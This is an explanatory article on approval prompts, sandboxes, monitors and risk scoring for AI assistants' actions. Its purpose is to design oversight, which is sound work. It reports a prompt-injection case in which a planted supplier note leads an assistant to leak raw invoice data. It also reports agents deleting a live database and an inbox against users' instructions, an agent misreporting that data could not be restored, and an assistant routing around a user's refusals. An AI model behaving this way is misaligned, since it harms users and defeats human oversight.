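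A ban has to cover every skill that can produce the banned result. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant at a Brazilian software company. Its developers found that blocking file deletion achieved little while the assistant could still delete files by running a command. Similarly, a ban on large refunds would fail if the assistant also had a general payment skill.

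### When asking is worth the cost

Asking makes sense when the loss it prevents is, on average, greater than the cost of the interruption:

ask if p × L × d > c

Here p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if a wrong action runs, d is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, and c is the cost of asking. The numbers below are invented and based on the clerk's time costing $60 an hour and each preview taking her 30 seconds.

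| | $400 refund | Tag edit that staff can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the action is wrong | 2% | 5% |
| Loss if it runs | $400 | $1, for a minute's correction |
| Chance the clerk catches it | 50% | 50% |
| Average saving from asking | $4.00 | $0.025 |
| Cost of asking | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Ask? | Yes | No |

The assistant gets tags wrong more often than refunds, but a wrong tag does so little harm that asking about each one would waste the clerk's time. With the same percentages, the company should ask about any refund above $50.

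The chance that a person will catch a mistake is the hardest number to estimate, because people often approve bad requests. A rough estimate is enough for the $400 refund, since asking would be worthwhile even if the clerk caught only one mistake in 16.

The formula treats each prompt separately, although one prompt can affect how carefully someone reads the next. Suppose the assistant handles 10 refunds and 40 tag edits a day, and the extra prompts for tags reduce the clerk's chance of catching a wrong refund from 50% to 30%. The tag prompts take $20 of her time and prevent about 60 cents of errors, while the additional wrong refunds she misses cost another $16. Asking about everything would therefore leave the company about $35 a day worse off than asking only about refunds.

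The same calculation works for a second reviewer. If a manager catches half of the mistakes that the clerk misses, the manager catches a further 25% of all wrong refunds. If the manager's time and the delay cost $3, a second review is worthwhile for refunds above $600. The manager may catch fewer than half, though, because a manager who sees the clerk's approval may check less carefully.

Averages are a poor guide when an action could cause a loss that a company couldn't survive or can't put a price on, such as a leak of tenants' bank details. Forbidding such an action is more sensible than calculating how much an approval prompt would save.

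### Pan and Hou's risk score

Few companies know how often each skill goes wrong, so some use a points system. In the work-order product that Pan and Hou describe, the developer gives each skill a base risk of low (0), medium (1), high (2) or critical (3). The software then adjusts it for the particular call:

| Condition | Adjustment |
|---|---|
| The call affects more than 10 records | +1 |
| The batch has more than 5 items | +1 |
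| The call reaches a different brand | +1 |
| The call overwrites published content | +1 |
| Nobody can undo the action | +1 |
| The call affects exactly one record | −1 |
| The call stays within the user's own store | −1 |

final risk = base risk + adjustments, kept between 0 and 3

A call that scores 2 or more waits for approval. Creating a ticket starts at 0. One ticket for the user's own store scores 0 − 1 − 1 = −2, the software raises this to 0, and the call runs. A batch of twelve tickets for several stores of the same brand scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 and waits. If all twelve are for the user's own store, the score drops to 1 and the batch runs without approval. That seems acceptable because staff can close unwanted tickets.

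The software scores each call separately, so an assistant that created the twelve tickets one at a time would make twelve calls that each score 0. The developer could prevent this by counting records across the whole task.

The deductions are more worrying for a refund. If the developer rates the refund skill as high risk, a refund to one of the store's own customers would still score 2 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 1 and run without approval, even though nobody can undo it. A $40,000 refund would score the same as a $4 one, because the amount isn't a factor. Each skill has a separate setting that marks it as needing approval, and a developer should turn that on for payments instead of relying on the score.

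Over four weeks, Pan and Hou counted 23 needless escalations in 1,247 calls that changed something, or 1.8%. In one case, the software stopped a headquarters manager's query across brands because nobody had given the manager's new role the right permission. On average, the software raised the risk level of 18.3% of calls that changed something. If that rate applies to these 1,247 calls, the software raised the risk level of about 228, and about one in ten of those escalations was needless.

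Pan and Hou don't report how many harmful calls ran without approval. A scoring rule could have very few needless escalations because it seldom escalates any call, so their figure shows that the rule causes little inconvenience but not that it is safe.

### What products ask about now

ChatGPT's behaviour depends on the account and its settings. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may ask for approval before taking an action that changes data, depending on the app's permissions, the context and the potential impact. It may also block an especially risky action without offering it for approval.

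OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists a setting that requires approval before every read or change and another that allows reads without approval. In company accounts, an administrator can choose a default for everyone and a different setting for a particular app. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes another option that approves low-risk actions automatically.

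In ChatGPT's developer mode, users can have ChatGPT remember their answer to a confirmation prompt for the rest of the conversation, but OpenAI recommends this only for applications they trust. With the Hartwell refunds, for example, if the clerk approved the $1,840 refund and had ChatGPT remember her choice, the premature $620 refund would go through without another prompt.

Workato tells developers to require confirmation for every skill that creates, changes or deletes records, grants access, or sends messages. It advises against confirmation for skills that only read, because the extra clicks wouldn't prevent any meaningful risk. The confirmation screen shows the inputs so the user can correct them. In one of Workato's examples, a user mentions two ticket numbers and the assistant updates the wrong ticket.

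In Workato, a skill that requires confirmation doesn't run when another automated process starts the assistant, because no user is present to confirm. This is safer than running the skill unapproved, but it could leave a nightly job unfinished. Workato suggests building a second version of the skill for unattended runs, with approval from someone such as a manager. Developers also have to test confirmations in a real conversation, because Workato's test mode leaves them out.

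Webex, Cisco's communications service, lets administrators choose between a moderated and an unmoderated mode for assistants that help call-centre staff. In moderated mode, according to the early-access document *Understand and manage AI-suggested actions*, the assistant fills in a form, which the employee can edit before clicking "Approve". Webex records the original suggestion and any edits, so a manager could see what the assistant tends to get wrong. In unmoderated mode, the assistant acts and then notifies the employee.

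Webex's example of an unmoderated action is updating a customer's contact details after the customer confirms them aloud. An employee can easily correct the record, but if the assistant mishears an email address, it may send the next message meant for the customer to a stranger. The company might therefore hold outgoing messages for a while after the address changes.

Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' design guidance, recommends simple approval for low-risk changes, such as adding tags, and an additional confirmation for deletions. It also says the assistant should tell the user beforehand whether they can reverse the change. In one example, the assistant notices that a server has no cost tags and asks whether to add them. Asking makes more sense there than in the tag calculation above, because the user never requested the tags and may not want them.

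None of this documentation reports how many mistakes the confirmations prevented.

### Sandboxes and prompts

Many software developers would rather limit what an assistant can reach than answer permission prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, originally let the model read files freely but needed the user's approval before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic then added a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. Inside it, the assistant can read files and change those in the project folder, but has no network access by default. The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, though this figure doesn't show how much harm it prevented.

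Developers also remove prompts themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. One developer complained to Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. Pinto and colleagues saw developers at Zup start in a mode that asked about every edit and command, then switch to an autonomous mode as they gained confidence.

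In August 2026 Anthropic replaced, for many users, most of Claude Code's permission prompts with an automated check. A model reviews each action and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

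There are also good arguments for asking people. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, argue that a request often doesn't contain enough information for any model to determine what the user wants. An attacker who can mislead the assistant may also be able to mislead the model that checks it. Of the 21 commercial systems they studied in April 2026, 15 asked for approval during a task and 16 let users limit what the assistant could reach, so at least 10 did both.

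Businesses often want to confirm even small actions. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* advertises that a company can require permission before an assistant edits a spreadsheet, sends an email or adds a calendar event.

The cost formula explains much of this disagreement. A developer may see dozens of prompts an hour and can usually restore a badly edited file from an earlier version. A finance clerk may approve ten refunds a day, each of which sends money out of the company. She can also understand a refund preview without technical training. Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge computer commands, so its product for them relies on a fixed boundary.

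A sandbox on the clerk's computer wouldn't make a refund safe, because the refund has to reach the bank to work. The company can set similar limits on the payment skill, such as a daily maximum of $500 or a rule that refunds go only to the account that paid. These limits reduce the possible loss, so the assistant can ask for approval less often, but they take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability.

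### Approving each action or the whole plan

The assistant could instead ask once about the whole task. Before doing anything, it might show the clerk this plan: "Find the duplicate payments, refund them, then email Hartwell an apology." Unlike a separate preview of each action, the plan would show her the unwanted email before any money moved.

People seem to engage more with plans than with requests to approve single actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single-action requests. This doesn't prove that users catch more mistakes in plans, because most single actions are routine and deserve approval, and a user may reject a reasonable plan just to change a detail.

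Pinto and colleagues added a planning mode because their assistant started editing files as soon as it received a request. Developers wanted to check its approach first on complex or high-stakes tasks, and they can now change or reject the plan before it runs.

But a plan has less detail than an action preview. When the clerk approves "refund them", the assistant hasn't yet searched the invoices, so she can't check the amounts or see that the $620 payment is still pending. Her approval should come with limits, such as two refunds at most, no more than $2,460 in total, and only to Hartwell Supplies. The software could stop and ask again if the assistant tried to exceed them. Or the assistant could stage the whole task, as Cordon does, so that she approves one list with the exact inputs.

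For longer tasks, it may be best to ask at a few points along the way, because an early mistake can otherwise spoil everything after it. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end. In the Hartwell task, a good place to stop would be after the invoice search, when the assistant has the amounts but hasn't moved any money.

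### Letting users write the rules

Users could also decide in advance which kinds of action need their approval. In August 2026 Yan tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant as it took the same 18 actions over a day, such as sorting email and booking travel. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond those tasks, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages.

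One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight of the necessary actions and referred the other ten, including all seven extra ones, to the participant. The third group first wrote four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approved every action (34 people) | Automated check (44 people) | Wrote rules (35 people) |
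|---|---|---|---|
| Extra actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when asked about an extra action | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the extra actions than the group that had to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points). The difference from the automated check was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

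This happened mainly because participants put off most decisions until the assistant asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 extra actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 when the assistant asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. For private data, "never" would have blocked every extra action without stopping any necessary one, but 23 of the 35 participants still chose "ask".

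The study doesn't show why the rule-writers approved more when asked. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but Yan didn't test this. Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later, without random assignment, but the gap was slightly larger among the participants who were randomly assigned. No real money or data was at risk.

People also sometimes want the extra action. All 31 rule-writers who received a prompt about calling the airport to confirm a flight approved the call, as did 30 of the 34 people who were asked to approve each action. Some of what Yan counts as weaker protection may therefore be people accepting a helpful suggestion. This explanation is less convincing for reading private messages, which rule-writers approved in 17 of 23 cases, compared with 12 of 34 in the other group.

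Rules of this kind also need software that recognises which skills they cover. Yan built a separate classifier that uses a language model to sort skills by their descriptions. When Yan simulated "never" rules, the classifier let through 14% of the skills the rules should have blocked. A company with a few dozen skills should probably have a person categorise them.

Yan suggests the software could turn repeated approvals into a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one familiar recipient, and ask the user to confirm it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or time pressure instead of a real preference. The software should therefore never adopt such a rule by itself, and it should show the user exactly what the rule would allow.

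### Whether the user can undo it

In an October 2026 study, Salerno and colleagues examined how software practitioners make these decisions in their own work. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 98.1% were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds of access, 69.2% were less willing to let an assistant delete files, and another 23.4% would never permit deletion.

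Besides the type of action, the interviewees considered what could go wrong and whether they could reverse it. One was cautious about deletion but relied on backups and version control to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues conclude that a permission prompt should state whether the user can undo the action and how, with stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. For the finance assistant, the prompt for a tag edit might read "you can undo this at any time", and the prompt for a refund might read "only Hartwell can return this money".

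These are self-reports from volunteers who work in software, so clerks may behave differently. But the conclusion fits the cost formula, because an action that is easy to undo usually causes a smaller loss.

Assistants also misinterpreted what interviewees' refusals covered. One interviewee refused several requests, and the assistant then stopped asking and continued by another route. If the clerk rejects a refund because Hartwell isn't owed anything, the assistant shouldn't offer Hartwell a credit note instead. A prompt could have separate buttons for "not this way" and "don't do this at all", and the second should block every skill that would have the same result.

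### What the law asks

In the United States, a preview can affect whether a customer is bound by a mistake. Under Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, an individual who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system can avoid its effect if the system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning anything received, and not have benefited from it.

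Suppose a customer orders packaging for personal use through the warehouse company's assistant and types 100 boxes instead of 10. The customer may be able to cancel the order under section 10 if the assistant places it immediately, but not if the assistant first shows "100 boxes, $900" and lets the customer change the number. The section covers the customer's own error, so it wouldn't help the clerk when her company's assistant pays the wrong Hartwell.

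Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it. Oversight must suit the system's risk and autonomy, but the article doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

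A refund assistant probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act, but an assistant that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit generally would be. The Act's rules for these high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a company that uses such a system should check which date now applies.

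## Whether people catch mistakes in a preview

The cost formula in the previous section used an invented figure, that a clerk catches half of the wrong actions she reviews. Researchers have measured how often people catch AI assistants' mistakes in a few settings. The share caught ranged from about three in four to fewer than one in seven, depending on what reviewers saw and how often mistakes came up.

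### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

Some mistakes can't be seen in the action itself. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". A note from one supplier contains a planted instruction, and the assistant follows it by copying the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor.

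The assistant is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, and software that checks each action separately would not catch the problem either. The request is wrong because of what the assistant put in the file several steps earlier. The paper calls this a cumulative violation, as opposed to a local violation, which anyone can recognise from the request alone (a payment to a banned account, for example).

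### An experiment with four approval screens

The paper's November 2026 experiment tested whether a better screen helps people notice both kinds of violation. The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each person one of four screens, with 20 people per screen. Each person approved or refused 12 actions, for 960 decisions in total. Half the actions violated the user's instructions. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

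- The short description said briefly what the assistant was about to do.
- The exact-inputs screen added the actual inputs of the call.
- The full log also quoted the user's original instructions and listed every earlier step in order.
- The consequence summary contained the same facts as the full log, but it highlighted the relevant steps and joined them into one statement.

In the invoice example, the summary included the words "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and showed that the action would send it to the auditor. There was no mention that this broke the user's rule, so the reviewer still had to make that judgement.

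| Screen | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Comprehension score | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consequence summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

Compared with people who had the short description, people with the consequence summary refused 37 more of the 120 unsafe actions and only 7 more of the 120 legitimate ones. But they still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions.

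Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The unsafe approval rate fell by 22.5 percentage points from the short description to the full log, and by another 8.3 points from the log to the summary. The summary's advantage over the log is statistically uncertain. After adjustment, it was an estimated 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. By a standard calculation, an experiment would need about 450 unsafe cases per screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this size, and this one had 120.

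There is somewhat better evidence that the summary saves time. People took about 5 seconds less per decision with the summary than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds). Participants rated both screens as much more tiring than the short description.

The summary made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with either screen. The researchers suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain such a chain, and that a diagram or step-by-step account might work better.

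### Checking the history automatically

A summary of an action's consequences needs a reliable source. The paper describes a monitor that records the calls the assistant makes and never uses the assistant's account of them. When the assistant writes a file, the monitor records which material went into it, and it keeps that record when the assistant copies the file. The monitor checks each consequential action as it comes up, whereas Cordon checks a whole staged task.

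The monitor compares the action with the user's instructions and returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete, so that an action isn't treated as safe just because evidence is missing.

The researchers tested the monitor without human reviewers on 120 unsafe and 120 harmless actions. It detected 107 of the unsafe ones (89.2%), returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It raised 5 false alarms. They then used the monitor to block both violations and unknowns. With one language model, the share of attacks that ended in an unauthorised action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The number of harmless tasks the assistant completed also fell, from 104 to 100 of 120.

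These results depend on complete records. When the researchers hid some events from the monitor, the share of cumulative violations it detected fell from 86.2% to 63.8%. The gate also blocked so many unknown cases that the assistant completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks. The tests used scripted scenarios and two small models, so the rates could be quite different for a current assistant in a real company.

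The monitor also needs a clear instruction to enforce. When it wasn't given the user's restrictions, it detected only 37.5% of cumulative violations and raised more false alarms. Software can check a restriction like "Summary totals only". "Refund the duplicate payments to Hartwell Supplies" is less helpful, because it doesn't say what to do about a payment that is still pending. The clerk's judgement is most useful in cases like that, and the paper suggests sending "unknown" results to a person with a note of what is missing.

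### How developers review actions in practice

People may be less careful in everyday work than in a 20-minute experiment. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding assistants. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 64 (61%) often approved at least one type of action without close review. These included running destructive commands and reading files that contain passwords. The figure was 67% among the other developers, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

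Careful code review doesn't catch actions that leave no trace in the code. An assistant can write a correct program and delete an unrelated folder along the way. Similarly, a clerk could check every figure in a month-end report without noticing that the assistant had also emailed it to a tenant.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with coding assistants, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used assistants, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

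Developers who inspected diffs, which show a file's lines before and after a change, were less likely to approve four kinds of risky action without looking closely. This is some evidence for before-and-after previews, although careful people may simply be more likely both to inspect diffs and to review risky actions closely. The answers are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent developers in general.

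In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding assistants misusing files, including confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the assistant act without asking them, and in 31 the approval prompt gave them too little useful information. A few reports involved both.

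In one example, a user asks OpenAI's Codex to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt shows a long line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the replacement and searches for the result. The user has to decipher all of this to learn that one word will change. A short prompt can be just as unhelpful, because a command like `python3 setup.py` looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

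These reports can't show how often review works, because people rarely post about a mistake they caught. But they suggest that clearer wording alone would have limited effect, since in most of the 105 cases nobody was reading prompts. Zhong and colleagues argue that people switch prompts off because they are frequent and uninformative. Their system holds file changes for one review at the end and interrupts only for sensitive access. On 112 routine tasks, it needed less input from users and matched the usual success rate of 99%.

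### Habituation

Habituation is the tendency to pay less attention to something after seeing it many times. A clerk who has approved fifty correct refunds in a row has learned that "approve" is almost always right, so she may click it before reading the fifty-first.

Researchers studied how people respond to permission requests and warnings long before AI assistants asked for approval. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people tend to accept consent dialogs without much thought if the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. Akhawe and Felt's results were more encouraging. In a large 2013 study of browser warnings, they found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design.

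A newer test suggests that the problem also affects prompts from AI assistants. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

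Habituation explains only part of this result, because even testers who had seen few prompts missed about five in six dangerous commands. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the test to support its switch to an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

The test also shows that a person may add little to an automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, or about 5%. A company that sends a clerk only the actions its software has already passed shouldn't assume she will catch half of the remaining mistakes. She may do better than the testers on mistakes that depend on what she intended, such as a refund to the wrong Hartwell.

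### What to put on the approval screen

Based on this evidence, the software could build the screen for a refund in five steps:

1. Restate the request in the user's own words, copied from the original message: "refund the duplicate payments to Hartwell Supplies". The clerk then doesn't have to remember what she asked for.
2. Show the exact target and the values before and after: "$1,840 to Hartwell Supplies, account ending 4471. Cleared payments on invoice 2041 fall from $3,680 to $1,840."
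3. State the consequence in one sentence, including any earlier steps that matter: "Hartwell will have paid this invoice once, and the company can't recall the refund."
4. Show gaps as gaps: "Not checked: whether Hartwell has already deducted the overpayment from its rent."
5. Take every line from the stored request and the company's records, never from the model's paraphrase, and let the clerk open the record behind each line.

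The line that states the action's consequence is the hardest to write without a model. For a common action such as a refund, the developer can write a fixed sentence and have the software fill in the invoice number and amounts from a dry run. If no fixed sentence fits, showing the facts without a summary is safer than having the model write one.

A clear summary can also mislead people if it is wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites an earlier study in which a display helped people find errors in an assistant's work faster but increased their false confidence. The experiment with four screens used only correct summaries, so it did not measure how many people would notice a wrong one.

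### A thousand proposed actions

Suppose the finance assistant proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are wrong, and clerks review all of them. If they performed like the people in the experiment, the short description and the consequence summary would give these results:

| | Short description | Consequence summary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions that run | 55.0% of 20 = 11 | 24.2% of 20 = about 5 |
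| Good actions refused | 8.3% of 980 = about 82 | 14.2% of 980 = about 139 |
| Review time | 1,000 × 16.3 seconds = 4.5 hours | 1,000 × 33.2 seconds = 9.2 hours |

The summary prevents about six more errors, but it takes an extra 4.7 hours and leads to 57 more needless refusals. The actual time would probably be longer, because the calculation uses medians and a few slow decisions can add a lot to the total.

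At $60 an hour, the extra review time costs about $280. If each needless refusal wastes another two minutes, that adds $114. Each additional error prevented costs about $64, which is worth paying to stop a mistaken $400 refund but not a mistaken tag edit.

With either screen, about nine out of ten refusals would block good actions, because good actions outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1 and even a low rate of needless refusals would block many. The assistant should make it easy to resubmit a refused action, with a new preview and the clerk's reason for refusing attached.

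### When wrong actions are rare

The calculation has a serious weakness. Half of the actions in the experiment were unsafe, compared with 2% in the example. People who see a violation in half the cases have more reason to keep looking than a clerk who may review fifty refunds before she sees a wrong one.

Psychologists have studied this problem in people who search images for rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of these misses to drifting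 attention, based on an experiment with 60 people.

Reading a refund preview differs from searching an X-ray, so these percentages don't apply directly. But clerks would probably miss more than the experiment suggests. If they caught only 13.6% of wrong actions, as in Anthropic's test, about 17 of the 20 wrong ones would run. They would probably also refuse fewer good actions, because people who rarely expect a problem tend to raise fewer false alarms.

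Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily mean fewer missed mistakes, because they all get used to seeing correct actions. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Using the majority opinion of seven students slightly increased the miss rate, because most students were wrong about cancerous cells more often than they were right.

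A company with several reviewers should let any one of them stop an action instead of taking a vote. Suppose three reviewers each have a 14% chance of catching a mistake. If their chances are independent, at least one catches it 36% of the time, but a majority does only 5% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because reviewers tend to miss the same convincing mistakes. Needless refusals would also increase.

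### Measuring reviewers with seeded errors

A company can test how well its reviewers catch mistakes by seeding errors, which means adding wrong proposals to the real ones and counting how many of the wrong ones reviewers approve. Anthropic's test worked this way. Airports have used the method for years under the name threat image projection. Their software adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

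The company shouldn't rely on asking reviewers how well they are doing. Although the rule-writers in Yan's study blocked fewer unwanted actions, their ratings of how much control they had didn't differ reliably from those of the other groups. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding assistant were confident even though they missed hidden defects.

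For the finance assistant, a seeded error might be a refund to Hartwell Medical that should go to Hartwell Supplies. Others could involve a payment that is still pending or an email nobody requested, because clerks may spot some types of error more reliably than others. The gate must block every seeded action even if the clerk approves it. The software should then immediately tell her that it was a test, so that she learns from it and doesn't try to correct a refund that was never made.

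If clerks approve 12 of 40 seeded errors, their unsafe approval rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 18% to 45%. If one in every 50 proposals contains a seeded error, a clerk who reviews ten refunds a day would need 200 working days to see 40 of them. Five clerks working at that rate would need 40 days. The company should also count the correct proposals that clerks refuse, because a clerk who refused everything would catch every seeded error.

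The seeded errors have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of the projected images, and 34% of the images appeared to contain visual flaws or unrealistic situations, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to recognise the fakes could score well and still miss a real weapon. Reviewers could likewise learn to spot a seeded refund if its invoice number doesn't exist, so basing the errors on mistakes the assistant has made is better.

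Seeding more errors into previews shows sooner how often people catch them, but it also makes errors more common, so people may catch a larger share than they would in ordinary work. In a field experiment by Epping and colleagues, people labelled images of blood cells on a commercial platform and got immediate feedback on test images mixed in with the real ones. When half of the test images were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the real images but raised more false alarms.

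It isn't clear that planting occasional errors in previews helps people catch real ones. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked added short bursts with many targets and feedback, but it also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases didn't improve detection compared with having two people read each image. Planted errors are therefore easier to justify as a way to measure how well people catch mistakes than as a way to train them.

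The company can use the results to decide where a person's approval is useful. If clerks catch 80% of refunds to the wrong customer but only 10% of refunds for pending payments, adding another line about pending payments to the preview may not help much. Having the gate refuse those refunds until the payment clears would be more effective.

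## Mistakes and attacks that the separation does not stop

A gate that refuses a refund until the payment clears works because the model can't skip it. Many assistants have only a written rule instead. In two public incidents, users told an agent to make no changes without their approval, and it deleted their data anyway.

### When the rule is only an instruction

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the coding agent of Replit, a platform for building and publishing applications. He had put the project under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing should change. Fortune (2025) reported that during the freeze the agent deleted the live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to that database while developing the application, and it kept making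 unauthorised changes despite eleven warnings in capital letters. More warnings would probably not have helped, because no software could intercept the agent's commands before they reached the database.

The agent later wrote that it had panicked when its queries came back empty. It also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. The same model produced both claims, so the one about panic isn't good evidence of what went wrong.

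Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better recovery tools, a planning-only mode, and automatic separation of the development and live databases. According to Replit's documentation, the agent's sessions now get the address of the development database, and the published application gets a different address for the live one, so an agent that ignores a freeze should damage only test data. The separation doesn't protect against mistakes in the application's code, which the agent also writes. If that code deletes customer records by mistake, it will delete them from the live database once someone publishes it.

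The other incident happened to Summer Yue, whose account Willison (2026) reproduces. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her Mac mini, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software shortens a long conversation so it still fits in the model. By her account, compaction removed the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting her email in bulk.

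She then sent the agent three messages in three minutes telling it to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer. The messages went into the same conversation that had already lost her first instruction. A stop button should instead halt the program or cut off its access to the mailbox, and it should work from a phone.

Her earlier test couldn't have revealed the problem, because a small inbox never triggers compaction. Anyone testing a written rule would also have to try it in very long conversations, and even if the model followed the rule in every test, that wouldn't guarantee that it follows the rule next time.

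### Moving the rule outside the model

The most dependable remedy is not to give an agent the power to do the damage. If Yue's agent had used a password that only let it read email, it couldn't have deleted any after losing her instruction. But a company can take away only the powers that a task doesn't need. The finance assistant has to be able to send refunds, so it also needs a gate.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe open-source software that works as a general gate. It checks each call that the model requests and returns "allow", "prompt" or "deny". The company or the user sets one of four modes:

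| Mode | What the assistant can do | What the software holds or refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Read and search | Denies every skill not marked as read-only |
| Workspace-write | Edit files in the project | Asks about broad commands and network use, and denies destructive commands |
| Full-access | Use ordinary skills | Still checks high-risk actions |
| Plan | Plan and inspect | Denies changes to files, memory and tasks |

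Agentao applies its rules in a fixed order. It first denies anything on a list of actions that are never acceptable. It then denies skills that write if the mode is read-only, and then anything forbidden for the current task. Next it applies the company's rules, and finally the rules of the mode. If no rule matches, the skill's setting determines whether the software asks first or runs the skill without asking.

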